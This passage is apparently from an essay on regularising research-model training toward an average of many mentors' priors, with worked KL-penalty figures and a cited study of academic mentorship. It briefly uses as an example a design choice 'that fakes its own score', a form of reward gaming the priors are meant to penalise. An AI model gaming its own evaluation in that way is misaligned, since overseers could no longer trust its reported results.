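Lowering β to about 0.012 would make the penalty for the move equally small with the mainstream prior alone, but it would also weaken the penalty on everything else the experts avoid. If all twenty heads give the cell design that fakes its own score one chance in 10,000, the penalty for choosing it every time is 0.46 at β = 0.05 and 0.11 at β = 0.012. With the averaged prior and β still at 0.05, the penalty stays at 0.46, because no mentor teaches that design. A variety of priors can therefore provide the useful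 part of the effect of lowering β, while loosening the model only toward directions that somebody with real training takes seriously.

This works only if some mentors' priors favor directions that the others neglect, because a direction that no mentor has taught remains improbable in the average. Twenty mentors who all trained with the same master would add almost nothing to the master's own prior, which is a reason to worry about fields where a few lineages supply most of the leaders. The differences also have to last. Chen and colleagues' research agents soon converged on similar methods even when they started from different human ideas. Holding each agent to its own anchor throughout training might preserve the variety better than only giving it a different starting point.

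The best human evidence for combining priors comes from *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018), which analysed almost 19,000 researchers, mostly in neuroscience and related fields. According to the summary in *Exploring the identity development of the budding neuroscientist at postgraduate level*, postdoctoral mentors mattered more than graduate mentors, mainly because trainees could combine the ideas of the two. Mentors whose expertise differed slightly from the trainee's also helped.

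Selection could also explain some of this, since a student who can win places with two good and different mentors is probably already unusual. Developers of research models can avoid this problem by making identical copies of a model, assigning each copy at random to the records of one mentor or several, and comparing their later choices.
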